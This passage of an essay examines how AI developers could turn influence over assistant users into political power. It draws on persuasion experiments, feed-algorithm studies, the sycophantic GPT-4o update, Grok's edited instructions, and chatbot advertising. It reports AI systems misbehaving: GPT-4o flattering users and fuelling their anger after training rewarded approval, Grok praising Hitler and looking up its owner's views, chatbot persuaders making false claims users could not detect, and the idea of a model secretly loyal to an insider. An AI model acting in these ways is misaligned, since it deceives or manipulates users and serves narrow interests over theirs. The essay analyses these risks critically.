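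Hardly any model refused to take part. In the second of the two experiments, Chen and colleagues found one conversation in which Claude declined to argue for its assigned side and discussed both sides instead.

### Chatbots against trained persuaders

An AI developer would gain less from a persuasive model if human campaigners could match it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with five groups of people, all arguing by text about ten British policies. The debaters among them had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They helped choose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win a £1,000 prize.

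| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

During the coaching, the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at each point in their old conversations. They still lost afterwards, but by a smaller margin.

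Speed explains much of the gap. An AI reply averaged 294 words and began in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' pace and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Participants also couldn't tell when the AI was wrong, as the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether they felt their partner had made things up.

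These persuaders were strangers who could communicate only by typing. A sister arguing in person, or a doctor whom the patient has trusted for years, may be more persuasive than a world champion typing to a stranger.

### From opinions to actions

A change of opinion matters politically only if people act on it. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults, using real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. People counted as having signed only if they entered their name and email address on a separate website. A conversation with a model that encouraged them to sign raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

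Across 15 combinations of model and instructions, the effect on opinions was almost unrelated to the effect on signatures (correlation 0.05). Arguing with facts was the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures, though it still added 16.2 points. Opinions changed mainly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while signatures came mainly from people who already had. A developer that wanted to change an election result might therefore find it easier to get one side's supporters to vote than to convert the other side's.

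People give up little when they sign a petition or donate part of a £1 bonus. In the expert-persuader experiments, participants could donate part of such a bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised donations by 21 pence per person, compared with about 7 pence for professional canvassers. About four and a half months later, participants got a new £1 bonus, and the earlier conversation had no detectable effect on how much of it they gave.

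### How quickly the effects fade

The effects of persuasion also fade. About a third of the effect in Lin's American experiment remained after a month, as did 36 to 42 percent of the effect in the British study of levers. Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted 2,782 of the people who had talked to an AI or a human persuader five to ten months earlier. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

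These figures describe a single conversation, whereas people return to an assistant every week. Suppose one conversation a month moves someone by *e* points and a third of the movement survives until the next. The effect builds up to

*e* + *e*/3 + *e*/9 + … = 1.5*e*

just after each conversation and falls to 0.5*e* just before the next. On these assumptions the fading never finishes, because the next push always arrives first. Nobody has tested whether the tenth conversation works as well as the first.

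### Turning X's algorithm on and off

A social media feed can change people's opinions just by selecting which posts they see. In 2023 users of X, formerly Twitter, could choose between two feeds. One showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. The other, the default, used an algorithm that added posts from other accounts, moved some posts up and hid others.

This choice allowed Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) to run the experiment in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* without the company's help. They recruited active American users through the polling firm YouGov, randomly assigned each person to one of the feeds, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. In all, 4,965 people completed the final survey. Before the experiment, 76 percent had used the algorithmic feed and 24 percent the chronological one, so some people had to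 turn the algorithm on and others had to turn it off.

| Outcome | Turning the algorithm on | Turning it off |
|---|---|---|
| Shares Republicans' policy priorities | +4.7 points | +0.9 |
| Calls the investigations of Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points | −1.0 |
| Has no positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 points | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 points | +0.2 |

All the changes in the first column are statistically significant, and none in the second column are. Across all the questions on policy and current events, turning the algorithm on moved people's views 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, enough to take an average user to about the 55th percentile. The first row concerns attention as much as belief, because users who had the algorithm turned on came to give more weight to issues such as inflation, immigration and crime.

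The algorithm didn't change which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other party. The shift in views came mostly from Republicans and independents, and Democrats' views hardly changed.

Gauthier and colleagues looked at which posts the algorithm showed people and which accounts they followed to find out why turning it off had no comparable effect. Conservative posts were about 20 percent more likely to appear in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, compared with 3 percent for liberal posts. Political activists appeared 27 percent more often and news organisations 58 percent less often. People who were new to the algorithm started following some of the conservative activists it showed them.

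Posts from those accounts then appeared in the chronological feed as well. By the end, the chronological feeds of people who had turned the algorithm on contained 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never used it, so turning it off would not have restored their earlier feed. Users who had been on the algorithm before the experiment already followed such accounts, and they kept following them after turning it off.

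The explanation fits the evidence but isn't certain. The effect of turning the algorithm on was measured in the 1,206 participants who had started on the chronological feed, a setting they had chosen themselves. They were slightly older and more educated than the others. Adjusting for such differences didn't change the result, but these participants may also have differed in ways the survey didn't measure, such as a desire for control.

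The experiment doesn't show that anyone at X designed the algorithm to favour conservatives. Other researchers had found that Twitter's algorithm prioritised right-wing content when the company introduced it in 2016, long before Elon Musk bought the platform.

### Why the Meta experiments found nothing

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. These users saw different political content and spent less time on the platforms, but the researchers detected no effect on their political attitudes or on polarisation. Many people took this as evidence that feed algorithms have little political influence.

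The two results are compatible because the Meta researchers only turned the algorithm off. Turning off X's algorithm had no detectable effect on attitudes either. Someone who had used Facebook for ten years had already chosen friends, groups and pages with the algorithm's help, and kept them when the feed changed. Measuring the algorithm's initial effect would have required people who had never used it.

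Experiments in which people leave a platform are consistent with this, since leaving also removes the accounts they follow. Gauthier and colleagues cite one in which deactivating Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarisation. Differences between the platforms may also explain some of the gap in results. X has more politics than most, and its algorithm in 2023 may have favoured one side more than Meta's did in 2020. We can't tell how much of the gap comes from the platform and how much from the direction of the switch until somebody runs an experiment that turns on a Meta algorithm for new users.

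If turning a system off doesn't change what people believe, that is only weak evidence that it had no influence when they first adopted it, because its effects can persist. Assistants could also have lasting effects. If an assistant recommends a newsletter and the user subscribes, the newsletter will keep arriving after the assistant is turned off.

### Influence that nobody asks for

People may be less alert to persuasion when they ask a chatbot for help with a sentence than when they discuss immigration with it. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, had 1,506 people write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone. Others had a writing assistant whose suggestions favoured one side, and they were about twice as likely to argue for that side. In a survey afterwards, their own opinions had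 moved in the same direction.

Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and other researchers then tested biased autocomplete suggestions on 2,582 people who were writing about other public issues. Opinions again moved towards the AI's position, and most participants didn't notice the bias. The suggestions influenced people more than reading similar arguments did, perhaps because people start to regard a sentence they have accepted into their writing as their own thought. Warning participants about the bias before or after the task didn't reduce the effect.

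These experiments suggest that offering people wording as they write is an easier way to influence them than persuading them to talk about politics for 14 minutes. Office workers write emails and reports all day, and many already accept suggested wording. But most of that writing has nothing to do with elections, and each experiment measured opinions soon after a single task.

An assistant can also narrow what people believe even when it has no slant. In the University of Copenhagen study, chatbots gave less varied information than Google search. The same group found that newer models tended to give more varied information than older ones, while larger models gave less varied information than smaller ones. Letting a model look up documents before answering increased variety, though not equally for every country.

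Less variety needn't mean that individuals learn less. Another recent experiment, which Hackenburg and colleagues cite, found that conversations with AI increased political knowledge as much as searching the internet did. The risk is to the population as a whole. If people use different sources, their mistakes partly cancel out when they argue or vote, but this doesn't happen if they all get the same wrong answer.

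### The case for minimal effects

Many political scientists doubt that any of this has much effect. Vargiu and Nai estimate that political advertising realistically changes how people vote by less than one percentage point. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman reviewed 49 field experiments on campaigning in American general elections and concluded that the average effect on people's choice of candidate was about zero. People have loyalties, pay little attention to politics and soon forget what they hear.

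Early tests of chatbots seemed to fit this pattern. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that neither tailored nor interactive AI messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no more persuasive than a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds.

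That second result no longer holds for newer models. In the 2026 experiments, which Kalla also helped to run, chatbots increased support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower in-state college fees by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video. But the video's result also supports the sceptics, because it suggests that surveys greatly exaggerate the effect of persuasion outside them. A short advert moved opinion by 13.5 points in a survey, while adverts in real campaigns move votes by less than one point. If the chatbot's effect shrank in the same proportion, it would be less than 1.5 points. This is a rough comparison, since an opinion about college fees is easier to change than a vote.

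Campaigns also have to get people to listen. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) summarises an estimate that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a chatbot and $100 with traditional methods, but that the traditional methods are currently easier to expand. Unlike participants in experiments, most voters aren't paid to talk about politics, and they can easily delete a message from a candidate's chatbot.

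Finally, campaigns have opponents. If both parties use equally persuasive chatbots, each will undo much of what the other achieves, as their adverts do now.

The last two objections are much weaker when the persuader is the developer of an assistant that people already use. The developer doesn't have to buy access to voters, because they come to it with questions, and no opposing campaign can put its case in the answers. Similarly, Hackenburg and colleagues say that when campaigns rent their AI, the suppliers could gain power by deciding which positions the models will argue for, even if both sides have equal access to the best models.

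### When half of voters use one assistant

Suppose candidates A and B are the only two in an election, and half of all voters use the same assistant. Its answers lean slightly towards B, and as a result 2 percent of its users switch from A to B. That is 1 percent of all voters. A's share falls by one point and B's rises by one, so the margin between them moves by two. In general,

change in margin = 2 × *r* × *s*,

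where *r* is the share of voters who use the assistant and *s* is the share of those users who switch. With 10 million voters, 100,000 people would change sides and the margin would move by 200,000 votes. A candidate who would have lost by 50.5 to 49.5 percent would draw level at 50 percent after only half of that movement, and win by a point after all of it.

Few voters switch, but they all switch in the same direction. If another assistant reached the other half of voters and moved 2 percent of them from B to A, the two effects would cancel out. The two-point shift also depends on several other assumptions, and the table shows the effect of changing each one separately.

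| Change to the example | Shift in the margin |
|---|---|
| None | 2 points |
| Only a quarter of voters use the assistant | 1 point |
| Half of those who leave A stay at home instead of voting for B | 1.5 points |
| A rival reaches a quarter of voters and moves 2 percent of them from B to A | 1 point |
| Two-thirds of the switchers change back before election day | 0.7 points |

The example also assumes that users turn out at the same rate as other voters, that the 2 percent is net of anyone the slant drives from B to A, and that neither A's campaign nor a journalist notices and responds.

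The most doubtful assumption is the 2 percent itself, which comes from no experiment. The Canadian and Polish results give some idea of what it would take. Treat their effect generously, as meaning that one conversation persuades one opposing voter in ten to switch, and assume that half of the assistant's users support A. If every user had such a conversation a month before the election and a third of the effect lasted, the share of users who switched would be

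0.5 × 0.10 × 1/3 ≈ 1.7 percent.

If only one user in ten had that conversation, the figure would be about 0.17 percent, and the margin would move by less than a fifth of a point. To reach 2 percent without any fading, two users in five would need to have the conversation just before they voted. The American effects were smaller, so an assistant would probably have to do more in the United States.

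Slanted answers to ordinary questions would reach many more people than conversations about candidates, but each answer would probably have less effect. No published experiment has measured how a year of slightly slanted answers affects voters, so *s* is unknown for a real assistant.

Even two points would decide only close elections. To overturn a ten-point lead with the same reach, a developer would need 10 percent of its users to switch. A slant that strong would be hard to hide, and it would persuade fewer people once discovered. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to correct misconceptions about economics and changed fewer minds among people who thought it was politically biased.

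## Who decides what the assistant says

If an assistant favours candidate B, someone at the developer may have made it do so, or training may have produced the bias without anyone asking for it. Developers shape answers at five points: the text a model first learns from, the training that follows, the standing instructions in each conversation, the sources the assistant consults, and the adverts around its replies.

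### Five places to change an answer

The deepest and slowest way to change what an assistant says is to filter its pre-training data, the enormous collection of text that a model first learns from. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, point out that a model can't give users information missing from this text unless later training or the conversation itself supplies it. But a developer who wants a different filter has to train a new model from scratch, which few companies can afford.

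Post-training then turns the model into an assistant. The developer collects ratings of possible replies, from people or other models, and adjusts the model to write more replies like the highly rated ones. The developer can also use written rules. In one method, a model criticises and revises its own replies to fit a list of principles, and the developer uses the results in further training. Editing the list is easier than collecting new ratings, though the company still has to run the training again. OpenAI reports in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year.

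A developer can change the assistant's standing instructions, also called the system prompt, without retraining the model, so an edit can reach users within hours. The effect is shallower than that of training, because the model keeps everything it has already learned. Instructions can also affect which sources the assistant trusts. In July 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI instructed its chatbot, Grok, to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased. In the same instruction, which Willison quotes, xAI told Grok that it didn't need to repeat this to the user.

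| Point of control | Who can change it | How soon users get the change | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training text | The team building a new model | When the next model comes out | Very little, apart from gaps they find by asking |
| Ratings and written rules in post-training | The teams that train and approve updates | Weeks or months, then a day or two for release | The rules, if the company publishes them, but not the ratings |
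| Standing instructions | Employees with permission to edit them | Hours | The text, if the company publishes it or a user extracts it |
| Choice of sources | Whoever runs the search tool or writes the instructions | Hours | The links in an answer, but not the pages it ignored |
| Paid placement | The advertising team | Hours | The label on an advert, but not the adverts other people get |

The times in the table are rough. Companies also differ in what they let outsiders see. When the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) compared developers in July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published none of the standing instructions for their leading models. Meta and DeepSeek let anyone download their models and write new instructions for them, but didn't disclose the instructions used in their own apps.

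Developers don't fully control these choices. According to Ball and Hackemann, China's internet regulator reportedly requires developers to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, plus 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse. About half of those prompts concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Western models' answers in Simplified Chinese also show some censorship, because the Chinese government has influenced so much of the available training text. An insider might also try to make a model secretly loyal to themselves, and then even the company's managers would be wrong about whom it served.

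### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI gave ChatGPT a new version of GPT-4o that flattered users. OpenAI said the model also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, and OpenAI conceded in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that a single default personality couldn't suit them all.

The update combined several changes meant to make better use of memory, recent data and user feedback. Nobody had asked for flattery, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main training signal, which had been limiting flattery.

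OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem. The new version did well on standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI ran no test for flattery before launches, although its staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Some of its expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the test results and user feedback and released the update. It later described this decision as wrong.

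By Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI could see from early use and user feedback that something was wrong. Late that night it edited the standing instructions, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. In less than a week, one company had changed how an assistant treated hundreds of millions of people and then reversed the change.

OpenAI corrected the behaviour quickly because it had central control of ChatGPT and because it wanted to fix the problem. The flattery was easy to notice and embarrassing. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that the behaviour clearly went against OpenAI's published rules. If the update had made ChatGPT a little kinder about OpenAI's own products, users would have had less to complain about and the company would have had less reason to hurry. OpenAI hadn't announced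 the update prominently because it expected the change to be subtle. It has since promised to announce even subtle updates, to test for flattery before launches, and to hold back a model over its behaviour even when its test metrics are good.

### Training for approval

A simplified model shows how flattery can appear without anyone intending it. Suppose that training gives each reply the score

*score* = (1 − *w*) × *quality* + *w* × *approval*,

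where *quality* comes from the developer's main signal, *approval* is how likely users are to press thumbs up, and *w* is the weight on approval. A user announces that they are leaving their job to open a café. With invented numbers, a reply that asks about their savings gets 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for approval, and a reply that calls the plan brave gets 0.6 and 0.9. The first scores 0.8 − 0.3*w* and the second 0.6 + 0.3*w*, so training favours the flattering reply as soon as *w* exceeds one third.

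Suppose *w* starts at 0.25 and two teams each propose a change that raises it by 0.05. The honest reply stays ahead after either change alone, but the two together bring *w* to 0.35 and put the flattering reply ahead. OpenAI's changes were more varied than this, but it similarly described improvements that looked fine separately and tipped the balance toward flattery when combined.

Ball and Hackemann trace training on human preferences to research from 2017. A developer can choose and brief the annotators who supply the ratings, and ask them to check a reply before they reward it. Ordinary users only react to the answer in front of them, and they may be upset, or mistaken about what would help. However, Ball and Hackemann worry that a developer could select annotators to favour an ideology.

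The GPT-4o update showed that this could go wrong in a widely used product. It isn't inevitable, since Anthropic's later study of Claude conversations found little bias of this kind in the program that scored Claude's replies during training.

Memory could make the problem worse, since an assistant that knows someone well has more information it can use to please them. OpenAI had seen memory add to flattery in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

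Some of this can fairly be called manipulation, even though no person is doing it. The model learns whatever wins approval, which includes telling people what they want to hear. This could help make people dependent, and a company has little reason to investigate why its users are happy and keep coming back. It would be a poor way to get candidate B elected, because it pushes each user further towards their own opinion.

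### Grok's political answers

Musk openly wanted different answers from Grok, which answers questions on his social network X. The first known change of 2025 came in February, when someone altered Grok's standing instructions to shield Musk and Donald Trump from the charge that they spread misinformation. In a post that Willison reproduces, xAI engineer Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation".

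xAI removed the instruction, but Grok's answers didn't fully recover. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) describes tests from April in which Grok no longer repeated its earlier criticism of the two men, although xAI maintained that the instructions hadn't changed. The company may have altered the model in some other way, for example through further training. Outsiders can't tell.

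In the early hours of 14 May someone edited the instructions again. Grok began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball or a picture of a dog. xAI said an unauthorised modification had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, in breach of company policy, according to Beebom's *xAI Responds to Grok's "White Genocide" Posts, Blames Unauthorized Modification*. The edit had bypassed the company's review process, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. xAI promised to prevent edits from bypassing review, monitor Grok's answers around the clock and publish Grok's standing instructions.

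Other changes followed Musk's own complaints. When a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk said he would "fix that by morning". According to WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025), the new answer was low fertility rates, a favourite concern of Musk's.

The *New York Times* measured the overall shift by asking Grok 41 political questions under the instructions xAI had used at different dates. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes one question, which was whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Under the May instructions, Grok declined to answer without neutral statistics. By 6 July, xAI had told it to be "politically incorrect", and it associated the left with more violent incidents.

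By 11 July more than half of Grok's answers had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. But about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues, according to the *Times* passage in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). A version for businesses, which ran without these instructions, gave much more neutral answers. So the instructions had a large effect, but xAI couldn't precisely control which way the answers moved.

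Instructions to an assistant can also misfire badly. On the night of 7 July an update brought a set of old instructions back into use, and the next day Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces the explanation from xAI, which blamed lines that encouraged Grok to offend "people who are politically correct", match the tone of the post it was answering and be engaging. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot. Willison noticed that the line about political correctness was not in the instructions xAI had published since promising in May to do so. He also quotes Ian Bicking, who doubted that a change of instructions could push other companies' models so far, and took the episode as a sign of looser safety work at xAI.

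The same month, users discovered that a new version, Grok 4, sometimes searched X for Musk's posts before it answered a controversial question. According to xAI, the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion, so it looked up what Musk or the company had said to align itself with them. If that explanation is right, nobody had told Grok to follow its owner's views. xAI then added an instruction to rely on independent analysis instead.

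xAI withdrew the South African material and the praise for Hitler within days, much as OpenAI had withdrawn its flattery. The move to the right lasted longer, because the people with the power to reverse it had wanted it. Journalists could document the shift but not undo it. Users who disliked it could go to another chatbot, and this is a large part of why one owner's opinions in one chatbot didn't amount to control of a society.

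### Paying for the answers

In May 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called adverts in AI answers "uniquely unsettling" and advertising a "last resort", according to Storyboard18. On 16 January 2026 the company announced that it would test adverts. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) promises that adverts won't influence answers and will be clearly labelled, that advertisers won't see conversations, and that the company doesn't optimise for time spent in ChatGPT.

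OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February, for adults on the free plan and the cheapest paid one. According to *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026), the company chooses adverts based on the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and their past reactions to adverts. It says it keeps adverts away from the topics of health and politics.

Under these rules, an advertiser can pay to appear next to the answer but not to change it. That is much milder than the sponsored-book experiment, in which the assistant did the selling. OpenAI has since moved a little closer to that experiment by testing sponsored agents, which began in September. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* describes how someone who clicks on an advert can chat with an agent that represents the business. Businesses can also publish a similar agent for free. In Digiday's *OpenAI's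 new business agents give brands a free way into the conversation*, OpenAI vice-president Benji Shomair said that signing up shouldn't affect how often ChatGPT recommends a business, though the details a business supplies could help it appear in more relevant conversations. An outsider would find it hard to tell whether a business appeared more often because it had signed up or because of the details it supplied.

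AdExchanger's *ChatGPT Ads Is Expanding To New Markets And Exploring New Ad Formats* reports that the advert labels also changed within months, from a shaded box with "sponsored" at the top to a small label at the side, with no box. OpenAI says its adverts are still distinct and that people shouldn't have to guess. But its advertising revenue is running well short of the $2.4 billion it first predicted for 2026. CNA's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries* links the expansion to a possible stock market listing. Under such financial pressure, a company can make adverts look more like answers through many small changes, without ever deciding to abandon its principles.

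Anthropic has decided to keep Claude free of adverts. *Claude is a space to think*, which explains the decision, gives the example of a user who mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant without adverts would explore the possible causes, whereas one that depends on them has to consider whether there is something to sell. Anthropic argues that even adverts kept separate from the answers would give it a reason to maximise the time people spend with Claude, and that such incentives tend to grow once revenue targets depend on adverts. It earns its money from subscriptions and business contracts, so the policy costs it less than it would cost OpenAI. Anthropic has not ruled out changing the policy, but promises to explain its reasons if it does.

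Perplexity, an AI search company, began testing adverts in 2024 and started removing them late in 2025. One of its executives told the *Financial Times* that adverts made users question every answer, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity pulls advertising from its search engine, calling itself an "accuracy business"*. EMARKETER reports that Perplexity had also struggled to make money from them, which may have mattered as much. Search Engine Land's *Perplexity stops testing advertising* notes that the company could still bring them back.

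It isn't clear that users will punish a company for advertising. EMARKETER cites an Ipsos survey in which 63 percent of American adults said that adverts in AI search results made them trust the results less. But OpenAI reported in March that its advertising test had no effect on its own measures of trust, and people often tolerate things in practice that they object to in surveys. Ending advertising also wouldn't remove every motive for steering users, since a company funded by subscriptions still gains when its users can't do without it.

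### What the developers promise

In January 2026 Anthropic published a new version of *Claude's constitution*, the document it uses to train its model, Claude. The company generally prefers to cultivate good values and judgement in Claude rather than give it strict rules. It wants Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself". *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a law review essay, identifies this encouragement to refuse as the most striking part of the document.

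In the October 2025 version of its *Model Spec*, OpenAI commits to not allowing its models to be used for manipulation at scale, for undermining human autonomy or for eroding participation in civic life. The models are supposed to follow a chain of command made up of the Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it aims to benefit humanity but, out of respect for human autonomy and intellectual freedom, does not want its models to pursue that goal on their own.

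OpenAI and Anthropic have made different choices about whom to trust. If OpenAI's leaders ever wanted to steer users, they could rewrite the Spec, and a model that followed the chain of command would help them do it. Anthropic tries to build some resistance into its model, but it also writes the constitution and can train another model. Its approach would probably work best against one employee acting alone, like whoever edited Grok's instructions on 14 May, and worst against a decision that the whole leadership supported. The code that Microsoft published for its models in September 2026 is only a draft, so there is little behaviour to compare with it yet.

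Published rules help outsiders identify breaches. Adler could call the GPT-4o update a breach because OpenAI had already discouraged flattery in writing. It is much harder to check whether the published rules are complete. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* explains that the company may give Claude supplementary guidelines on subjects such as medical advice, though these should never conflict with the constitution. A commenter quoted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* points out that a company could start keeping its real rules secret without breaking its word, unless it has committed to keep publishing them in full. The commenter also worries about models that a company uses only internally, perhaps for lobbying, under rules that nobody outside has read.

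The company can also change the rules. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Zvi Mowshowitz says it is far too early to make Claude's constitution hard to amend, but notes that Anthropic hasn't settled who is in charge of amending it. Users have no claim under the constitution. Anthropic wrote it with Claude as the main audience, and Lawfare describes it as a guide for training and steering the system, not a charter of rights for users. Without a legal duty of loyalty, a user who catches an assistant breaking its developer's rules can complain or leave.

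Testing what an assistant does is more reliable than reading its rules, and the *Times* needed only 41 questions to detect the change in Grok. The test worked because Grok had the same instructions for everybody. Personal agents with years of information about their users could favour candidate B only when talking to undecided voters in one district, and a journalist who opened a new account to test one would get balanced answers.

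## How influence over users could become power over a society

Suppose an assistant helps a candidate win a close election. The winner still has to deal with courts, newspapers, civil servants and the opposition. The assistant's developer would have power over the whole society only if it could repeatedly get what it wanted from institutions like these, even when they objected.

A company with many users can try to turn its influence over them into power over a society in four ways. It can ask its users to put pressure on politicians, take away a service that others need, charge organisations that need to reach those users, or advise the people who vote and govern. Most of the evidence comes from social media and search, because AI assistants are still new.

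### Asking users to call Congress

In March 2024 a committee of the US House of Representatives was considering a bill to make the Chinese company ByteDance sell the video app TikTok. TikTok showed its American users a notice warning of a "total ban", asked for their ZIP code and gave them a link to call their representative. Axios' *Furious Congress plows forward with TikTok bill after user revolt* (2024) reports that calls swamped congressional offices. One aide said staff had turned off the phones, at the risk of missing people who urgently needed help.

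The committee then approved the bill by 50 votes to 0. Members were angry about the calls and about the word "ban", because the bill let TikTok stay if ByteDance sold it. Raja Krishnamoorthi, one of the bill's sponsors, told CBS News that the appeal showed why the law was necessary. He also said most of the notifications had gone to children, but TikTok told Gizmodo it had sent them only to adults.

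Very few users have to respond for this to work. If an app has 400,000 users in a congressional district and one in a thousand calls their representative, the office gets 400 calls. TikTok's callers already wanted to keep the app, so TikTok didn't need to change anyone's mind. In the petition experiments, too, most of the extra signatures came from people who already agreed with the cause.

TikTok created pressure overnight but didn't get the vote it wanted, partly because everybody knew who had organised the calls. An assistant might do better by offering to help each user write to their representative. Every letter could give different reasons in different words, so an office would struggle to tell a company's campaign from real public concern. Politicians might respond by ignoring all letters, and then people with no connection to the campaign would lose a way of being heard.

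### Taking news away from Canada

Canada's Online News Act of 2023 requires large platforms to pay news organisations whose work they carry. Google agreed to pay $100 million a year. Meta instead removed news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada, and it still refuses to pay, according to Western Standard's *Federal government in discussions with Meta over return of news content*.

In *Old News, New Reality*, Parker, Ross and colleagues (2024) examined the first year. Canadian news outlets lost 85 percent of their engagement (responses such as likes, comments and shares) on the two platforms. Other platforms didn't make up for the loss, so the outlets' total engagement on social media fell by 43 percent. Of 713 local outlets that had been active on social media, 212 stopped posting there. Some may have kept publishing elsewhere, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effects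 of Meta's decision from those of local newspapers' other troubles.

In an earlier survey, only 22 percent of Canadians knew that Meta had removed the news. When Lavigne, Park and colleagues repeated the question for *The News Canadians Actually See* (2026), still only 41 percent of Facebook users and 26 percent of Instagram users knew. Most of those who knew had adapted, often by going straight to news websites, but about a quarter had changed nothing or had turned away from news.

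People who don't know that something has disappeared can't look for it elsewhere or complain. They also see other things in its place. Lavigne and colleagues found that political influencers are attracting a growing share of attention in Canada, and that they made unsourced claims in YouTube and TikTok videos much more often than news organisations did (76 percent against 31 percent).

Meta may now get what it wants. In January 2026 Marc Miller, the minister responsible, said the government stood by the value of the law, according to Global News' *Ottawa, Meta remain in talks to restore news after ban*. Shankar's *News 'very likely' coming back to Meta platforms in Canada* (2026) reports that by November Meta's head of public policy in Canada was calling the return of news "very likely". MediaPolicy.ca's *Rumours of demise swirl for the Online News Act* (2026) cites an anonymous official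 who suggested that the government was ready to accept Meta's terms. But the United States has also been pressing Canada over the law in trade talks, so it's unclear how much of the change is due to Meta.

Meta could wait because it seems to have lost much less from the break than the newspapers did. An AI developer could make a stronger threat against a country whose hospitals and tax offices ran on the developer's model. It would also have more to lose, because those customers pay and a rival could offer to serve them instead.

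### Making businesses pay to be found

AI Overviews are summaries that Google's AI writes and shows with some search results. To measure their effect on other websites, Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, had 1,065 Americans use a browser extension for two weeks early in the year. The researchers randomly assigned some participants to see Google as usual. For others, the extension removed the summaries and moved the remaining results up so that nothing looked missing. They assigned a smaller group to AI Mode, Google's conversational version of search, but many in that group dropped out.

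In the latest version of the paper, according to PPC Land, a summary cut clicks on organic results, the ones nobody pays for, by 39.8 percent. Searches that ended without any click rose by 34.5 percent. The April draft, which put the first figure at 38 percent, also gives the underlying rates: people made 0.61 organic clicks per search without a summary and 0.38 with one. Google showed summaries for about 42 percent of searches, so they cost other websites roughly

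42 × (0.61 − 0.38) ≈ 10 visits

for every 100 searches.

*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) had found a similar gap in ordinary browsing. Users clicked on a result in 8 percent of visits to pages with a summary and 15 percent of visits to pages without one. Unlike the experiment, that study couldn't rule out that people ask different questions when summaries appear.

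Clicks on adverts didn't change, so a shop or newspaper that relied on free visitors from Google now has more reason to buy adverts. Agarwal and Sen didn't measure whether websites bought more adverts or whether prices rose, so their experiment shows how Google could create a need to pay for visitors, but doesn't show that Google has earned more as a result. Users who saw summaries were as satisfied with their searches as those who didn't, which gave Google no reason to limit them.

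Websites have few good ways to respond. In an article about the experiment, Agarwal and Sen explain that a publisher who keeps its work out of the summaries may gain nothing, because it will still lose clicks to summaries built from other sources. Google could pay publishers for their content, but then they would depend on Google for income, and small publishers would have little bargaining power. A newspaper that got its readers and revenue from one company might hesitate to investigate it.

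### Advising voters and officials

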